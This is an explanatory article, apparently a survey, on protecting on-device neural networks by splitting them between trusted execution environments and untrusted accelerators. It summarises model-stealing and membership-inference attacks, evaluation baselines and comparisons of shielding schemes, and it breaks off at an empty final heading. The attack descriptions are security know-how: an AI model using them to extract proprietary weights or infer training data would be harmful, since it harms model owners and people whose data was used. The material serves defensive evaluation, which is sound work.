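# Partitioning neural networks between secure hardware, device and cloud to resist extraction

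## Why a model is split and who the attacker is

Model partitioning is a way to run a neural network on hardware that the network's owner does not trust. Part of the network runs where the person holding the device cannot inspect it, either in an isolated area of the device's processor or on a remote server. The rest runs on the device's ordinary hardware, which is much faster than the isolated area but open to inspection. This is meant to let a company ship a model to its customers without giving them a copy they could reuse or resell.

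Companies ship models to users because local inference (running a trained network on the user's own device) has advantages. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists better privacy, faster answers and continued service without a network connection. But a user who has the model on their device can extract it by reverse engineering the app or dumping the device's memory. Encrypting the model file does not prevent this, because the weights must be unencrypted in memory while the processor computes with them. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected and the others encrypt only the file. Researchers have given the problem plenty of attention. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, found that about half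 of the defence papers deal with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers.

### What there is to steal

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on; the vector that it passes on is its activation. For the third layer of a simple network the rule is

a₃ = f(W₃a₂ + b₃)

where a₂ is the activation of the second layer, W₃ is a matrix of weights, b₃ is a short vector of further weights and f is a simple non-linear function, often one that just replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the values in W and b. They are what the company paid for, and what a thief wants.

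Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the computation. If the activations have 4,096 entries, multiplying by W₃ takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while applying f takes 4,096 small steps. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) measured the non-linear steps at about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier. Graphics processors (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), here called accelerators, are built to do these multiplications quickly. This creates a difficulty throughout the subject, because the operations that use the secret numbers are the ones that most need the fast, untrusted chip.

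Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have the same problem, complicated by a second kind of heavy computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts a transformer's operations into linear maps, which contain the proprietary weights; products between tokens inside attention, which contain no weights but require computation that grows with the square of the text's length; and steps that need little computation, such as normalisation. Linear maps and attention products both need a lot of computation, so designers usually want both on the accelerator.

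Few owners train such a network from scratch. Most start with a public checkpoint, a set of pretrained weights that anyone can download, and fine-tune it on private data. This saves them a great deal of money. But the resulting model, called the victim model, often stays close to the checkpoint, which gives an attacker a good first guess at every weight the owner hides.

### What a TEE guarantees

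A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. Arm's TrustZone is the most common version in phones and other small devices. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide for system developers, describes a processor that is always in either a secure or a non-secure state. In the non-secure state, every address leads to non-secure memory, so software cannot even refer to a secure location. The ordinary operating system and the apps run in this state, which Arm calls the normal world (many papers say "rich execution environment", or REE). A small, separate set of programs runs in the secure state and handles jobs such as key management.

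TrustZone applies the same division to other chips on the device. Only a component that the hardware marks as secure may read secure memory. Wang and colleagues explain that manufacturers normally mark the NPU as non-secure when the device starts, because ordinary apps need it for tasks like photo editing. A network inside the TEE therefore has to run on the main processor.

With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a program sets aside a region of memory called an enclave, which the processor encrypts and isolates from the operating system. An enclave can also produce a remote attestation, a digital signature over its own code that a distant party can check with the manufacturer's public key. A model's owner can use the attestation to confirm that the right program is running before sending it a decryption key.

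### Why the whole model does not simply go inside

Memory is the more obvious obstacle. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts the secure memory of typical edge devices at around 16 mebibytes. The cheapest microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 MB, while VGG16 takes up roughly 500 MB. Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, takes up 8 GB even when compressed to 8 bits per weight.

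Speed is another reason to split a model. The literature that motivated partitioning often says that running a network wholly inside a TEE makes it up to about 50 times slower. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), for example, cites this figure from Tramèr and Boneh. Tramèr and Boneh compared a GPU with an enclave running on a single processor thread, so much of the gap probably reflects the lack of an accelerator rather than isolation itself. The user waits just as long whatever the cause. When Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a development board's main processor, the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt; the board's NPU made that stage 12.5 times faster.

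Some of these limits have since changed. Intel's server processors now support up to 512 GB of protected memory per socket, where older ones stopped at 256 MB. But Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer chips, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) that mature TEEs on GPUs are largely confined to recent NVIDIA server hardware. Neither the larger protected memory nor the GPU TEEs help much on a phone. The more serious challenge to partitioning is Wang and colleagues' own system, which runs an entire language model inside TrustZone with a modest loss of speed. It enlarges the secure memory when inference begins and gives the TEE temporary access to the NPU through a small secure driver. That driver is part of the device's trusted software, which an app developer presumably cannot change alone, so the old constraints still apply to many companies.

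Cryptography can compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, with no special hardware to trust, but it is far slower than even an enclave. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that one leading protocol of the time reached at most a thousandth of the enclave's throughput, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) also gives slowness as the reason for not using encrypted computation for language models. The work that follows therefore keeps a small part of the computation inside the TEE and sends the heavy arithmetic out.

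### The standard attacker

The first systems of this kind were designed to protect users. Tramèr and Boneh wanted to keep users' inputs private on somebody else's server and to check that the server computed correctly, but they did not try to hide the weights from the untrusted processor. By 2020, Mo and colleagues had turned to devices in users' hands, where the user is the potential thief and the aim is to protect the model and what it reveals about its training data.

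Most later work assumes much the same attacker, who owns the device and controls its operating system. The attacker can read everything in the normal world, including the accelerator's memory, and can record every value that crosses the boundary between the protected and exposed parts. Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker collect the different obfuscated versions of the same weights that a TEE produces over time. The attacker knows how the protection works, can infer the network's architecture and can identify the public checkpoint that the model's owner started from.

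The attacker can also query the model like any other customer and keep the answers. Researchers usually limit the number of queries to under 1% of the size of the original training set. Some limit is necessary because an attacker with enough answers could train a rival model from them alone, however good the split. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the device returns only a label ("cat") and not the network's confidence in each possible label. All 24 popular Android apps they checked behaved this way. The assumption does not fit language models well, because their output is a long text.

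The attacker wants a substitute model that does the same job about as well, not an exact copy of the weights. Because the model's answers always leak some information, a split can at best leave the attacker no better off than if the entire network were inside the TEE. Researchers use that case as the benchmark for their designs.

Two further assumptions favour the defender. Zhou and colleagues describe their attacker as "honest-but-curious", meaning that the device carries out the protocol correctly while its owner watches. A real owner has no reason to follow the protocol, and could send the TEE carefully chosen false activations and study its output. The other assumption, which most papers share, is that the TEE itself is secure. Zhang, Zhou, Wang and their colleagues all exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory access. Wang and colleagues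 also exclude physical attacks on memory, while acknowledging that TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption. This is a strong assumption when the attacker has physical possession of the device, but it isolates the question of how much the exposed part of the model reveals when the TEE is secure.

### One inference, step by step

Suppose a phone app classifies photographs with a four-layer network, and its owner has put the third layer in the TEE. This example works like DarkneTZ, which Mo and colleagues built. The model file stores layers 1, 2 and 4 unencrypted and layer 3 encrypted. When the app starts, before the user takes a picture, the TEE decrypts layer 3 with a key from its secure storage.

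| Step | Where it happens | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| The app turns the photo into a vector, a₀ | Normal world | a₀, which the attacker may choose freely |
| Layer 1 computes a₁ | Accelerator | W₁, b₁ and a₁ |
| Layer 2 computes a₂ | Accelerator | W₂, b₂ and a₂ |
| The app places a₂ in shared memory and calls the TEE | Boundary | a₂, as it goes in |
| Layer 3 computes a₃ | TEE | Nothing, if the TEE holds |
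| The TEE places a₃ in shared memory | Boundary | a₃, as it comes out |
| Layer 4 computes the score for each label | Accelerator | W₄, b₄, all the scores and the final label |

The attacker sees a₂ and a₃ for every photograph they submit, but never W₃, the matrix that turns one into the other. Each pair gives them more information about W₃. They also have the other three layers and can use the third layer of the public checkpoint as a starting point for the missing one. Because layer 4 runs unprotected, they see every score, while an ordinary user would see only a label.

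DarkneTZ places the final layers in the TEE. If layer 4 is hidden instead of layer 3, the attacker still sees its input, a₃, but the only output they see is the model's final answer. Protection therefore depends on the position of the hidden part, its size, and whether the activations cross the boundary in plain form.

### Four things to hide

The most direct option is to hide chosen layers of a finished model, as in this example. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is weak because fine-tuning may spread private information through every layer, including those left outside the TEE. Their own design, TEESlice, decides the split before training. The owner keeps a public checkpoint unchanged as the exposed part, then trains a small private part that attaches to it and runs inside the TEE.

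Weight obfuscation sends all the large matrices to the accelerator in disguised form and keeps only the key secret. If W is the true matrix and X the input, the accelerator multiplies X by the disguised W, and the TEE uses the key to recover XW with a small computation, such as putting shuffled columns back in order. The remaining option needs no TEE on the device. The owner keeps part of the model on a server, and the device must contact the server whenever it needs that part.

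## Measuring protection by building a substitute model

Whichever of these options an owner chooses, they need to know how much the exposed part reveals. The number of hidden weights is a poor measure of this, because an attacker may be able to replace a missing layer with little effort. Researchers therefore build the best substitute model they can from what the device exposes and measure how well it performs the victim model's task.

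### The goal and the two baselines

A partition succeeds if the exposed part helps the attacker no more than the victim model's outputs already do. Zhang and colleagues presented a test of this at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

To interpret an attack on a partitioned model, researchers also need its results in two extreme cases. The black-box baseline is the attacker's result when the whole model is hidden and the attacker has only its outputs and the public checkpoint. The unshielded baseline is the attacker's result when all the weights are exposed, so the attacker can use the stolen model as it is.

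The black-box attacker must have the checkpoint, or the comparison would count publicly downloadable knowledge as a leak from the exposed layers.

### The three-phase attack

In the first phase of the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, the attacker assembles a starting network. They work out the victim's architecture from the exposed part and the outputs, then download a public checkpoint with the same or an equivalent architecture. They replace the checkpoint's weights with the victim's wherever the device exposes them. For the four-layer photo classifier, whose third layer runs in the TEE, layers 1, 2 and 4 of the starting network come from the device and layer 3 comes from the checkpoint.

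This phase depends on the defence. If the owner hides scattered weights instead of whole layers, the attacker copies the exposed weights individually. If the owner disguises the weights, the attacker must undo the disguise first, as Zhang and colleagues did for about 95% of the weights in one scheme. They automated the rest of the attack, but a person must still study each defence for this phase.

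In the second phase, the attacker sends inputs to the victim, records the labels it returns, and trains the starting network to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues used code from Knockoff Nets, an existing method for copying a model through its outputs. CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, has 50,000 training images, so the usual 1% limit on queries allows 500 images, or five per category. That is very little data for teaching a whole network a new task, but it may be enough to adjust one public layer between layers copied from the victim.

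The third phase uses the finished substitute for membership inference, which means determining whether a particular example was in the victim's training data. If the examples are photographs of faces, this could reveal whose pictures the company used. The method relies on the fact that networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. The device does not show the victim's confidence, but the attacker can read the substitute's, and a close copy tends to show the same pattern.

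The attacker still needs a rule for deciding how much confidence indicates membership. To get one, they train a "shadow" model on separate data of the same kind, so they know which examples it has seen. They use its confidence scores to train a small classifier that separates members from non-members, then apply it to the substitute's scores. In the tests, half the examples were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

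Zhang and colleagues trained separate victim models for this phase, and these had largely memorised their training data. Their ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, scored 99.99% on its CIFAR100 training images but only 61.69% on new ones. Such a large gap makes it easy to tell which images the model was trained on, so the results probably overstate the risk for a model trained more carefully.

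The three-phase attack is also weaker than it could be because it uses only the exposed weights and the final labels. An attacker could instead train a replacement for the hidden layer directly on the activations recorded at the boundary. A design that leaves its activations in plain form may therefore resist the three-phase attack but still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

### Four measurements of the same theft

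Let V(x) be the victim's label for an input x, S(x) the substitute's label and y the correct label. Two of the measurements are shares of a set of test examples:

accuracy = share of examples where S(x) = y

fidelity = share of examples where S(x) = V(x)

Fidelity measures how often the substitute agrees with the victim, including on examples the victim gets wrong. A thief who wants a working product cares mostly about accuracy, while someone who wants to predict the victim's behaviour cares about fidelity.

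The attack success rate is the share of inputs altered to fool the substitute that also fool the victim. The attacker makes these inputs by slightly changing ordinary ones until the substitute mislabels them, which is fairly easy when every weight is visible. For membership inference, the main measure is the share of examples that the attacker correctly sorts into members and non-members.

The table gives all four measurements for ResNet18 on CIFAR100. The partitioned model uses DarkneTZ with only the last layer in the TEE.

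| What the attacker has | Accuracy | Fidelity | Attack success rate | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (unshielded baseline) | 81.63% | 95.40% | 100.00% | 82.75% |
| All weights except the last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.11% | 75.72% | 99.68% | 81.10% |
| Labels only (black-box baseline) | 15.41% | 15.49% | 25.98% | 50.00% |

Hiding the last layer lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by about 11 points and its fidelity by about 20, but barely changed the other two measurements. Even a mediocre copy could produce inputs that the victim model misclassified nearly every time, so an owner worried about manipulation can't rely on the copy's low accuracy alone as evidence of protection.

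The conference version of the paper omits the fidelity and attack success results, which are on a website instead. The longer version includes them, but for one of the other schemes, the attack success rates are identical to the fidelity figures in all 20 cases, presumably because of a copying error.

### Turning the results into a score

Zhang and colleagues summarise each attack by its relative accuracy, which is the substitute's accuracy divided by the black-box baseline. A score of 1.00× means that the exposed part gave the attacker nothing measurable. For the ResNet18 example, the scores are

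unshielded: 81.63 / 15.41 = 5.3×

DarkneTZ: 70.11 / 15.41 = 4.5×

Another way to use the same numbers is to calculate how much of the distance between the two baselines the attacker covered:

(70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22 = 83%

These two scores can give different impressions. Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet18 on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that they sorted into four categories. The black-box baseline was 45.41%, the attack on DarkneTZ reached 85.65% and the unshielded baseline was 90.78%. DarkneTZ's relative accuracy of 1.9× looks much safer than the 4.5× on CIFAR100. But the attacker closed 89% of the gap between the two baselines, which is slightly worse for the owner than on CIFAR100.

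The ratio is lower because the black-box attacker already does fairly well with only four categories, so even a perfect substitute could not score more than 2.2× on this task. Membership inference cannot exceed 2×, since guessing is right 50% of the time. The attack on DarkneTZ therefore scores only 1.6× for membership inference on CIFAR100, although it closed 95% of the gap.

The same ratio can even describe a fully exposed model and a well-protected one. Zhang and colleagues fully exposed BART, a small language model, on a task where it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The attacker scored only 1.23× because the black-box copy was already right 68.87% of the time. TEESlice, whose exposed part is a public checkpoint, also averages 1.23× on image classifiers, but there the ratio means that the attacker gained little.

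The share of the gap is easier to compare across tasks, though it becomes unstable when the two baselines are close together. I would not trust either score without seeing the accuracies used to calculate it.

### Where to set the pass mark

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful theft. Zhang and colleagues start from the black-box baseline. They accept a configuration C of a defence when

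|Security(C) − Security_black| < Δ

where Security is the attacker's result and Δ is a small tolerance. Among the configurations that pass, they look for the one that needs the least computation in the TEE.

Zhou and colleagues start from the victim. In their 2026 work on language models, an attack succeeds if

accuracy of substitute ≥ accuracy of victim − δ

with δ set to five percentage points for classification tasks. This criterion suits an owner whose main fear is a competitor with an equally good product.

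These two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence. On CIFAR100, the substitute built from DarkneTZ is 11.5 points less accurate than the unshielded model, so the attack failed by the five-point rule. But the substitute is also 54.7 points more accurate than the black-box attacker's, so the defence failed badly by the other rule. An owner can therefore truthfully report that no attacker came within five points of the victim's accuracy, even when the defence exposes most of what makes the model valuable.

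A fixed threshold is also sensitive to small inconsistencies in the reported accuracies. For ResNet18 on UTKFace, Zhang and colleagues list the victim's accuracy as 86.97% and the unshielded baseline's as 90.78%. The two should match, because without shielding the attacker has the victim model itself, and the paper does not explain the difference. The substitute's accuracy of 85.65% is within five points of the victim's but 5.13 points below the baseline's.

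Exact recovery of the weights would be a much stricter standard for the attacker, but the wrong one, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two entries of a layer's output and making the matching swap in the next layer's weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged. An attacker's failure to recover the original weights is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence that the model is protected.

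Measuring recovery can still help explain why an attack works. Zhou and colleagues compared each recovered part of the disguise with the true one, over three runs on one model, and found an almost complete match. The attack's success is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from the final training on labelled data.

### Choices that change the score

A larger query budget raises the black-box baseline, because the attacker can eventually learn the task from labels alone. The ratio then falls towards 1.00× even though the device exposes the same weights. A result at one budget is weak evidence about other budgets, so it is better to test a range. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice at 12 budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries, the largest of which equals 60% of the CIFAR100 training set. They found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and the black-box baseline (p = 0.81),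 which is reassuring but does not prove that they are equal.

The baseline also depends on how well the researchers train it. On SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences as positive or negative, the black-box copy of BART scored 50.92%, and Zhou and colleagues got 51.17% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small language model. Both results are about what guessing would give. They may reflect poor training as much as the difficulty of the attack, and a weak baseline makes every ratio larger.

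Richer model outputs should also make the black-box attacker stronger and leave less for a partition to protect. A label chosen from 100 categories carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, while a language model's reply may contain hundreds of words, each chosen from thousands. An attacker who can see the probability of each possible word also learns how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

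Existing tests provide little evidence about this case. Zhou and colleagues attacked models that can generate text, but scored the copies on classification tasks with two or three possible labels. A copy that classifies sentences well may not generate text well.

A defence that seems strong can be weak against an attacker who knows the public checkpoint. According to Zhang and colleagues, DarkneTZ's original evaluation covered only attackers who did not start from a pretrained model or public data. But more knowledge does not always produce a better attack. Against TEESlice on CIFAR100, with ResNet18 as the original victim, an attacker who knew the structure of the private part reached 10.90%, while one who knew only the public backbone reached 18.33%, perhaps because the simpler network was easier to train. A defender should test against several kinds of attacker and report the result for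 the strongest.

Chance also affects the results, particularly when the attacker has only a few hundred examples. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which researchers control with a number called a seed. Zhou and colleagues used a single seed for their main comparison, and Zhang and colleagues report one figure per case with no measure of spread.

The TEESlice results suggest that the variation could be large. The attacker who knows only the backbone has a public ResNet18 and the victim's labels. The black-box attacker has the same things when the victim is a ResNet18, so their results should be similar. On STL10, another image collection, the results were 32.77% and 21.66% respectively, a ratio of 1.5×, although neither attacker had any private weights. The labels came from two slightly different victims, so chance may not explain the whole difference. Still,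 small departures from 1.00× in a single run are hard to interpret.

### Why the attack must fit the defence

The choice of attack probably matters more than any of these settings. Zhou and colleagues tested six ways of disguising weights, five from earlier papers and one that combined those five methods. They first copied the disguised weights into the substitute and trained it. On average these substitutes scored between 0.63× and 0.66×, so all six defences appeared to work perfectly. When they used an attack designed to undo the disguises, the scores rose to 1.44× or 1.45×, compared with 1.46× for the unshielded baseline.

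Both tests used the same defences, but in the second the attacker made use of how they worked. An adaptive test gives the attacker the full design of the defence, apart from its secret keys, and requires a serious effort to exploit it. Without an adaptive test, a low score may only mean that the researchers used an unsuitable attack.

A score well below 1.00× is a warning sign that the attack used the exposed weights badly. An attacker who gets 0.65× with those weights would do better to ignore them and start from the public checkpoint, so the low score is not evidence of protection beyond the black-box baseline.

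Low scores can also distort an average. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 1.00× for their new defence, but the nine results range from 0.78× to 1.31×. A sensible attacker would use the black-box copy rather than accept less than 1.00×, and counting the lower scores as 1.00× raises the average to about 1.06×. In the worst case for the owner, the substitute scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box copy and 94.14% for the unshielded model. That attacker closed 37% of the gap between the copy and the unshielded model, although chance may account for some of it.

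Zhou and colleagues tested the new defence with the attack they had built for the older schemes, without adapting it or changing its settings, and they say that their results do not establish general security. The defence's survival of this one attack is weak evidence that it would survive an attacker who had studied it.

### What a perfect score leaves open

An attacker can still copy a model through queries even if the partition scores 1.00× against the best possible attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for TEESlice and regard defences against it as a separate problem. They say black-box copying usually takes tens of thousands of queries.

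That number is less of an obstacle on a device than on a server, where the owner can count requests and block a suspicious customer. Zhang and colleagues take 30 images per second as the minimum speed for a real-time service. At that speed, an attacker could label 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR100 training set, in about 28 minutes. The tests assume the attacker stays within a 1% limit, but the partition doesn't enforce it. Finding enough suitable images may be harder than labeling them.

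If a model is easy to copy from its outputs, hiding its weights will not protect it for long, even if they are hidden perfectly. Partitioning therefore helps most when suitable inputs are scarce, when the outputs reveal little, or when something else limits the number of queries.

### A checklist for reading a security claim

- Do the researchers report both baselines as plain accuracies? Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a low ratio reflects good protection or an easy task.
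- Does "secure" mean that the attacker did no better than with outputs alone, or only that the copy fell some distance short of the victim?
- Did the attacker start from the most useful public checkpoint, and did the black-box attacker have the same one?
- Did the attacker use everything the device exposes, including activations at the boundary?
- Did someone design an attack for this particular defence, knowing everything about it except the keys?
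- How does the result change with the query budget, and what would stop a real attacker from exceeding the largest budget tested?
- Do the outputs in the test match those of the real product, especially if the product generates text?
- How many seeds did the researchers use, and how bad was the worst case behind the average?
- If the claim covers privacy, did they test membership inference separately, and how heavily had the victim memorised its training data?

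## Choosing which layers to shield

An owner who shields layers of a trained model wants to hide as little as possible while still making a thief's copy useless. Designers have tried shielding the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, a random selection of layers, and the layers that score highest on some measure of importance. Each rule is a guess about where in the network the private information is.

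### Last layers and first layers

Mo and colleagues, who designed DarkneTZ, guessed that a network's most sensitive information is in its last layers. They based this on earlier research, which found that the first layers of an image classifier learn general features, such as colours, that transfer well to other tasks, while the last layers learn what is specific to the task, such as the identity of a face. Other research had found that the last layer reveals the most about which examples a network trained on. DarkneTZ therefore puts the last layer in the trusted execution environment (TEE) first, then adds earlier layers, working backwards, while there is room.

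Their evidence comes from membership inference. The attacker fed examples to the network and recorded what the exposed layers produced, including activations and, in some tests, gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. The attacker then trained a classifier on these records to separate members from non-members. Mo and colleagues measured the attack's precision, the share of examples labelled as members that were members. Guessing would give about 50%.

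When the TEE hid the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR100, the attack's precision fell from 84.7% to 51.1%. On a much deeper network, with 110 layers, it fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second image dataset, but those results add little because the attack reached only 54% to 57% precision there without any protection.

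Hiding the last layer may have worked mainly because it hid the model's outputs. In a further test, Mo and colleagues left the other layers exposed and used the TEE only to control the final scores. Precision again dropped to about 50%, which suggests that the attack depended on seeing those scores. If so, an attacker who rebuilds the last layer can recover usable scores. Zhang and colleagues attacked DarkneTZ this way and identified members correctly 64% of the time on average, over 12 combinations of network and dataset. The two results are not directly comparable because the teams used different networks and measures, but the rebuilt layer probably explains much of the gap. Mo and colleagues did not test model stealing.

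*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) shields the first layers to keep the input private, not to protect the weights. Its example is a homeowner who sends security-camera footage to a cloud company for analysis but doesn't want the company to see it. The output of an image classifier's first layer still resembles the original picture, but the resemblance fades with each layer. Serdab therefore runs the early layers in an enclave until their output is sufficiently unlike the picture, then runs the rest on ordinary hardware.

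This can leave most of the network inside the enclave. Elgamal and Nahrstedt address this by dividing the layers between two enclaves on different machines, which pass encrypted data to each other and process different video frames at the same time. The network can then be split at any layer, because no unprotected machine can read the intermediate data. Their fastest arrangement ran 4.7 times faster than a single enclave.

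Later researchers evaluated Serdab's rule as a way to protect models, and it looks like a poor choice even before any test. If the first layers learn general features, they are the easiest for an attacker to replace with layers from a public checkpoint. A bad result for Serdab in a model-stealing test is therefore evidence against using its rule for this new purpose, but it doesn't measure whether Serdab hides the homeowner's footage.

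### Large weights, random layers and critical layers

A scheme that Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude selects individual weights instead of whole layers. It puts the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in the TEE, along with the simple non-linear steps between layers. Its designers presumably chose the largest weights because they have the most influence on a layer's output, so a network without them should work badly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the designers tested it only against attackers who did not start from a pretrained model or public data.

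Hiding the largest weights may do little against an attacker who has the checkpoint that the victim model was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so a weight that is large in the victim was probably large in the checkpoint too, and the attacker could look up its approximate value there. The weights that best distinguish the victim from the checkpoint are the ones that changed most, and these need not be large.

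*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) chooses at random instead of working out which layers matter. It first finds all the operations whose output scales in proportion to their input, including matrix multiplications and convolutions (operations that apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image). It then picks a fixed share of these at random, disguises their weights by multiplying them by secret numbers, and sends them to the GPU. The rest stay in the enclave. Much of the computation can move to the GPU this way, since convolutions account for 93.5% of it in VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16.

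Choosing which layers to hide at random makes sense if the disguise works, because the exposed layers should then reveal nothing, whichever they are. Shen and colleagues report that SOTER protected models about as well as an enclave containing the whole network. If an attacker can remove the disguise, however, SOTER only hides a random selection of layers.

According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier system called AegisDNN ranks layers by how critical they are, which it learns using silent data corruption (errors that change a result without causing a crash). It keeps the critical layers in the enclave and moves less critical ones to the GPU, with their weights unprotected, until each inference meets a deadline set by the user. A tighter deadline therefore leaves more layers unprotected.

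Measuring how much corrupting a layer harms the network's answers also seems a doubtful way to choose which layers to hide. If a layer is identical to the one in the public checkpoint, corrupting it could ruin the answers, so it would rank as critical, but hiding it would protect nothing because its weights are already public.

### The same attack against five schemes

Each team had tested its own rule differently, so Zhang and colleagues compared the rules using a single attack. They reviewed 15 papers, excluded five that did not fit their threat model or reduced accuracy too much, and sorted the other ten into five groups. They tested one scheme from each group. In the group containing AegisDNN and SOTER, they chose SOTER because it was newer, so they did not test AegisDNN's ranking separately.

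Each scheme used the configuration its paper recommended. DarkneTZ hid the last layer, Serdab the first four layers, Magnitude 1% of the weights and SOTER 20% of the layers. The fifth scheme, ShadowNet, keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE and disguises every other layer, rather than selecting layers to hide. The victim models were AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each fine-tuned on four image datasets: CIFAR10 (ten categories), CIFAR100, STL10 and UTKFace.

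The table shows the averages over these 12 cases. The relative scores come from Zhang and colleagues' results table. The average accuracies, and the share of the gap between the two baselines that the attacker closed, were calculated from their 12 individual results.

| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Share of the gap closed | Relative accuracy | Membership inference, relative to guessing |
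|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unshielded baseline) | 84.2% | 100% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 78.3% | 90% | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.8% | 91% | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 76.0% | 86% | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 73.1% | 82% | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| Non-linear steps, with the rest disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.2% | 90% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
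| Everything (black-box baseline) | 24.3% | 0% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

None of the schemes protected the model nearly as well as hiding all of it. Even with SOTER, the best on average, the attacker closed about four fifths of the gap between hiding the whole model and no protection. The table gives ShadowNet a relative score of 4.28×, the same as no protection, but its 12 individual results average only 3.98×. The difference comes mostly from AlexNet, where the attack on ShadowNet did badly on two of the four datasets. At 3.98×, ShadowNet is still about level with DarkneTZ and Serdab.

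SOTER's lead comes mostly from AlexNet, where the attacker's copy reached only 37.60% accuracy on STL10 and 58.86% on UTKFace, compared with 76.55% and 90.01% without shielding. On the other two networks, copies stolen from SOTER averaged 81.7%, almost the same as the 82.2% for DarkneTZ. SOTER chooses layers at random, so its results may depend on which layers it draws, and an average over many draws would be a fairer test.

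Zhang and colleagues also tested two deeper networks, ResNet34 and VGG19. On these, SOTER went from the best of the four selection rules to the worst, with a relative accuracy of 4.87×, against 5.01× for no protection. Magnitude became the best, at 3.76×. This is a strong reason not to treat the small differences in the table as evidence that one rule is better than another.

Magnitude's results on the deeper networks vary even more widely around their average. With ResNet34 as the victim, the stolen copy scored 14.31% on CIFAR10 and 45.87% on UTKFace, about what an attacker gets from labels alone. With the same setting, the copy scored 74.68% on CIFAR100 and 70.94% on STL10.

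The two good results could mean that Magnitude happened to hide the right weights, or that the attacker's training failed, for instance because the victim's weights and the checkpoint's fitted together badly in that network. The membership-inference results for the same two cases were about 56%, so the exposed weights still seem to have leaked some information.

All of these victim models were image classifiers. Shen and colleagues evaluated SOTER on six models, including a transformer, and a random rule can be applied to any architecture. But Zhang and colleagues tested only the two baselines and their own design on BART, their one language model, so their comparison gives no direct evidence about how the older selection rules perform on transformers.

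### How much has to stay inside

To find how much of a network needs shielding, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks while moving a growing part of each network into the TEE. They recorded the smallest shielded part at which the attacks did no better than the black-box baseline, measuring its size as a share of the network's arithmetic operations. They left out ShadowNet because it has no setting for how much to shield.

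| Rule | Needed against model stealing | Cases that needed the entire network | Needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.1% | 8 of 12 | 16.5% |
| First layers | 94.9% | 11 of 12 | 68.5% |
| Largest weights | 90.6% | 6 of 12 | 56.1% |
| Random layers | 95.4% | 10 of 12 | 42.3% |

To prevent model stealing, these rules had to hide between 82% and 95% of the computation on average, and in 35 of the 48 tests they had to hide the whole network. These figures are somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues tried only a few sizes. For random layers, they tested 70%, 90% and 100%, so a network that needed 92% would count as needing 100%. A finer search would lower the averages a little, but the rules would probably still have to hide most of the computation.

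Hiding this much defeats the purpose of splitting the model. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If a network takes one unit of time on the GPU, it takes 30 in the TEE, and a split with a share *s* of the work in the TEE takes

30*s* + (1 − *s*)

At *s* = 0.82 this comes to about 24.8 units, so the split network is only 1.2 times as fast as one that runs entirely in the TEE. At *s* = 0.95 the gain is about 5%. The real gain would be smaller, because the formula ignores the time needed to move data across the boundary.

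Membership inference is easier to stop. Shielding the last layers reduced the attack to random guessing when the TEE ran 16.5% of the computation on average. By the same formula, such a network would run about five times faster than one entirely in the TEE. This supports Mo and colleagues' view that memorization of individual training examples shows up mostly in a network's last layers. But they underestimated how much must be shielded. Shielding one layer did not stop an attacker who could rebuild it, and ResNet34 on CIFAR100 needed 55% of the computation inside the TEE.

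An owner who only wants to keep the training data private might reasonably shield the last few layers, but this would do little to stop a competitor from copying the model.

### Why no fixed fraction works

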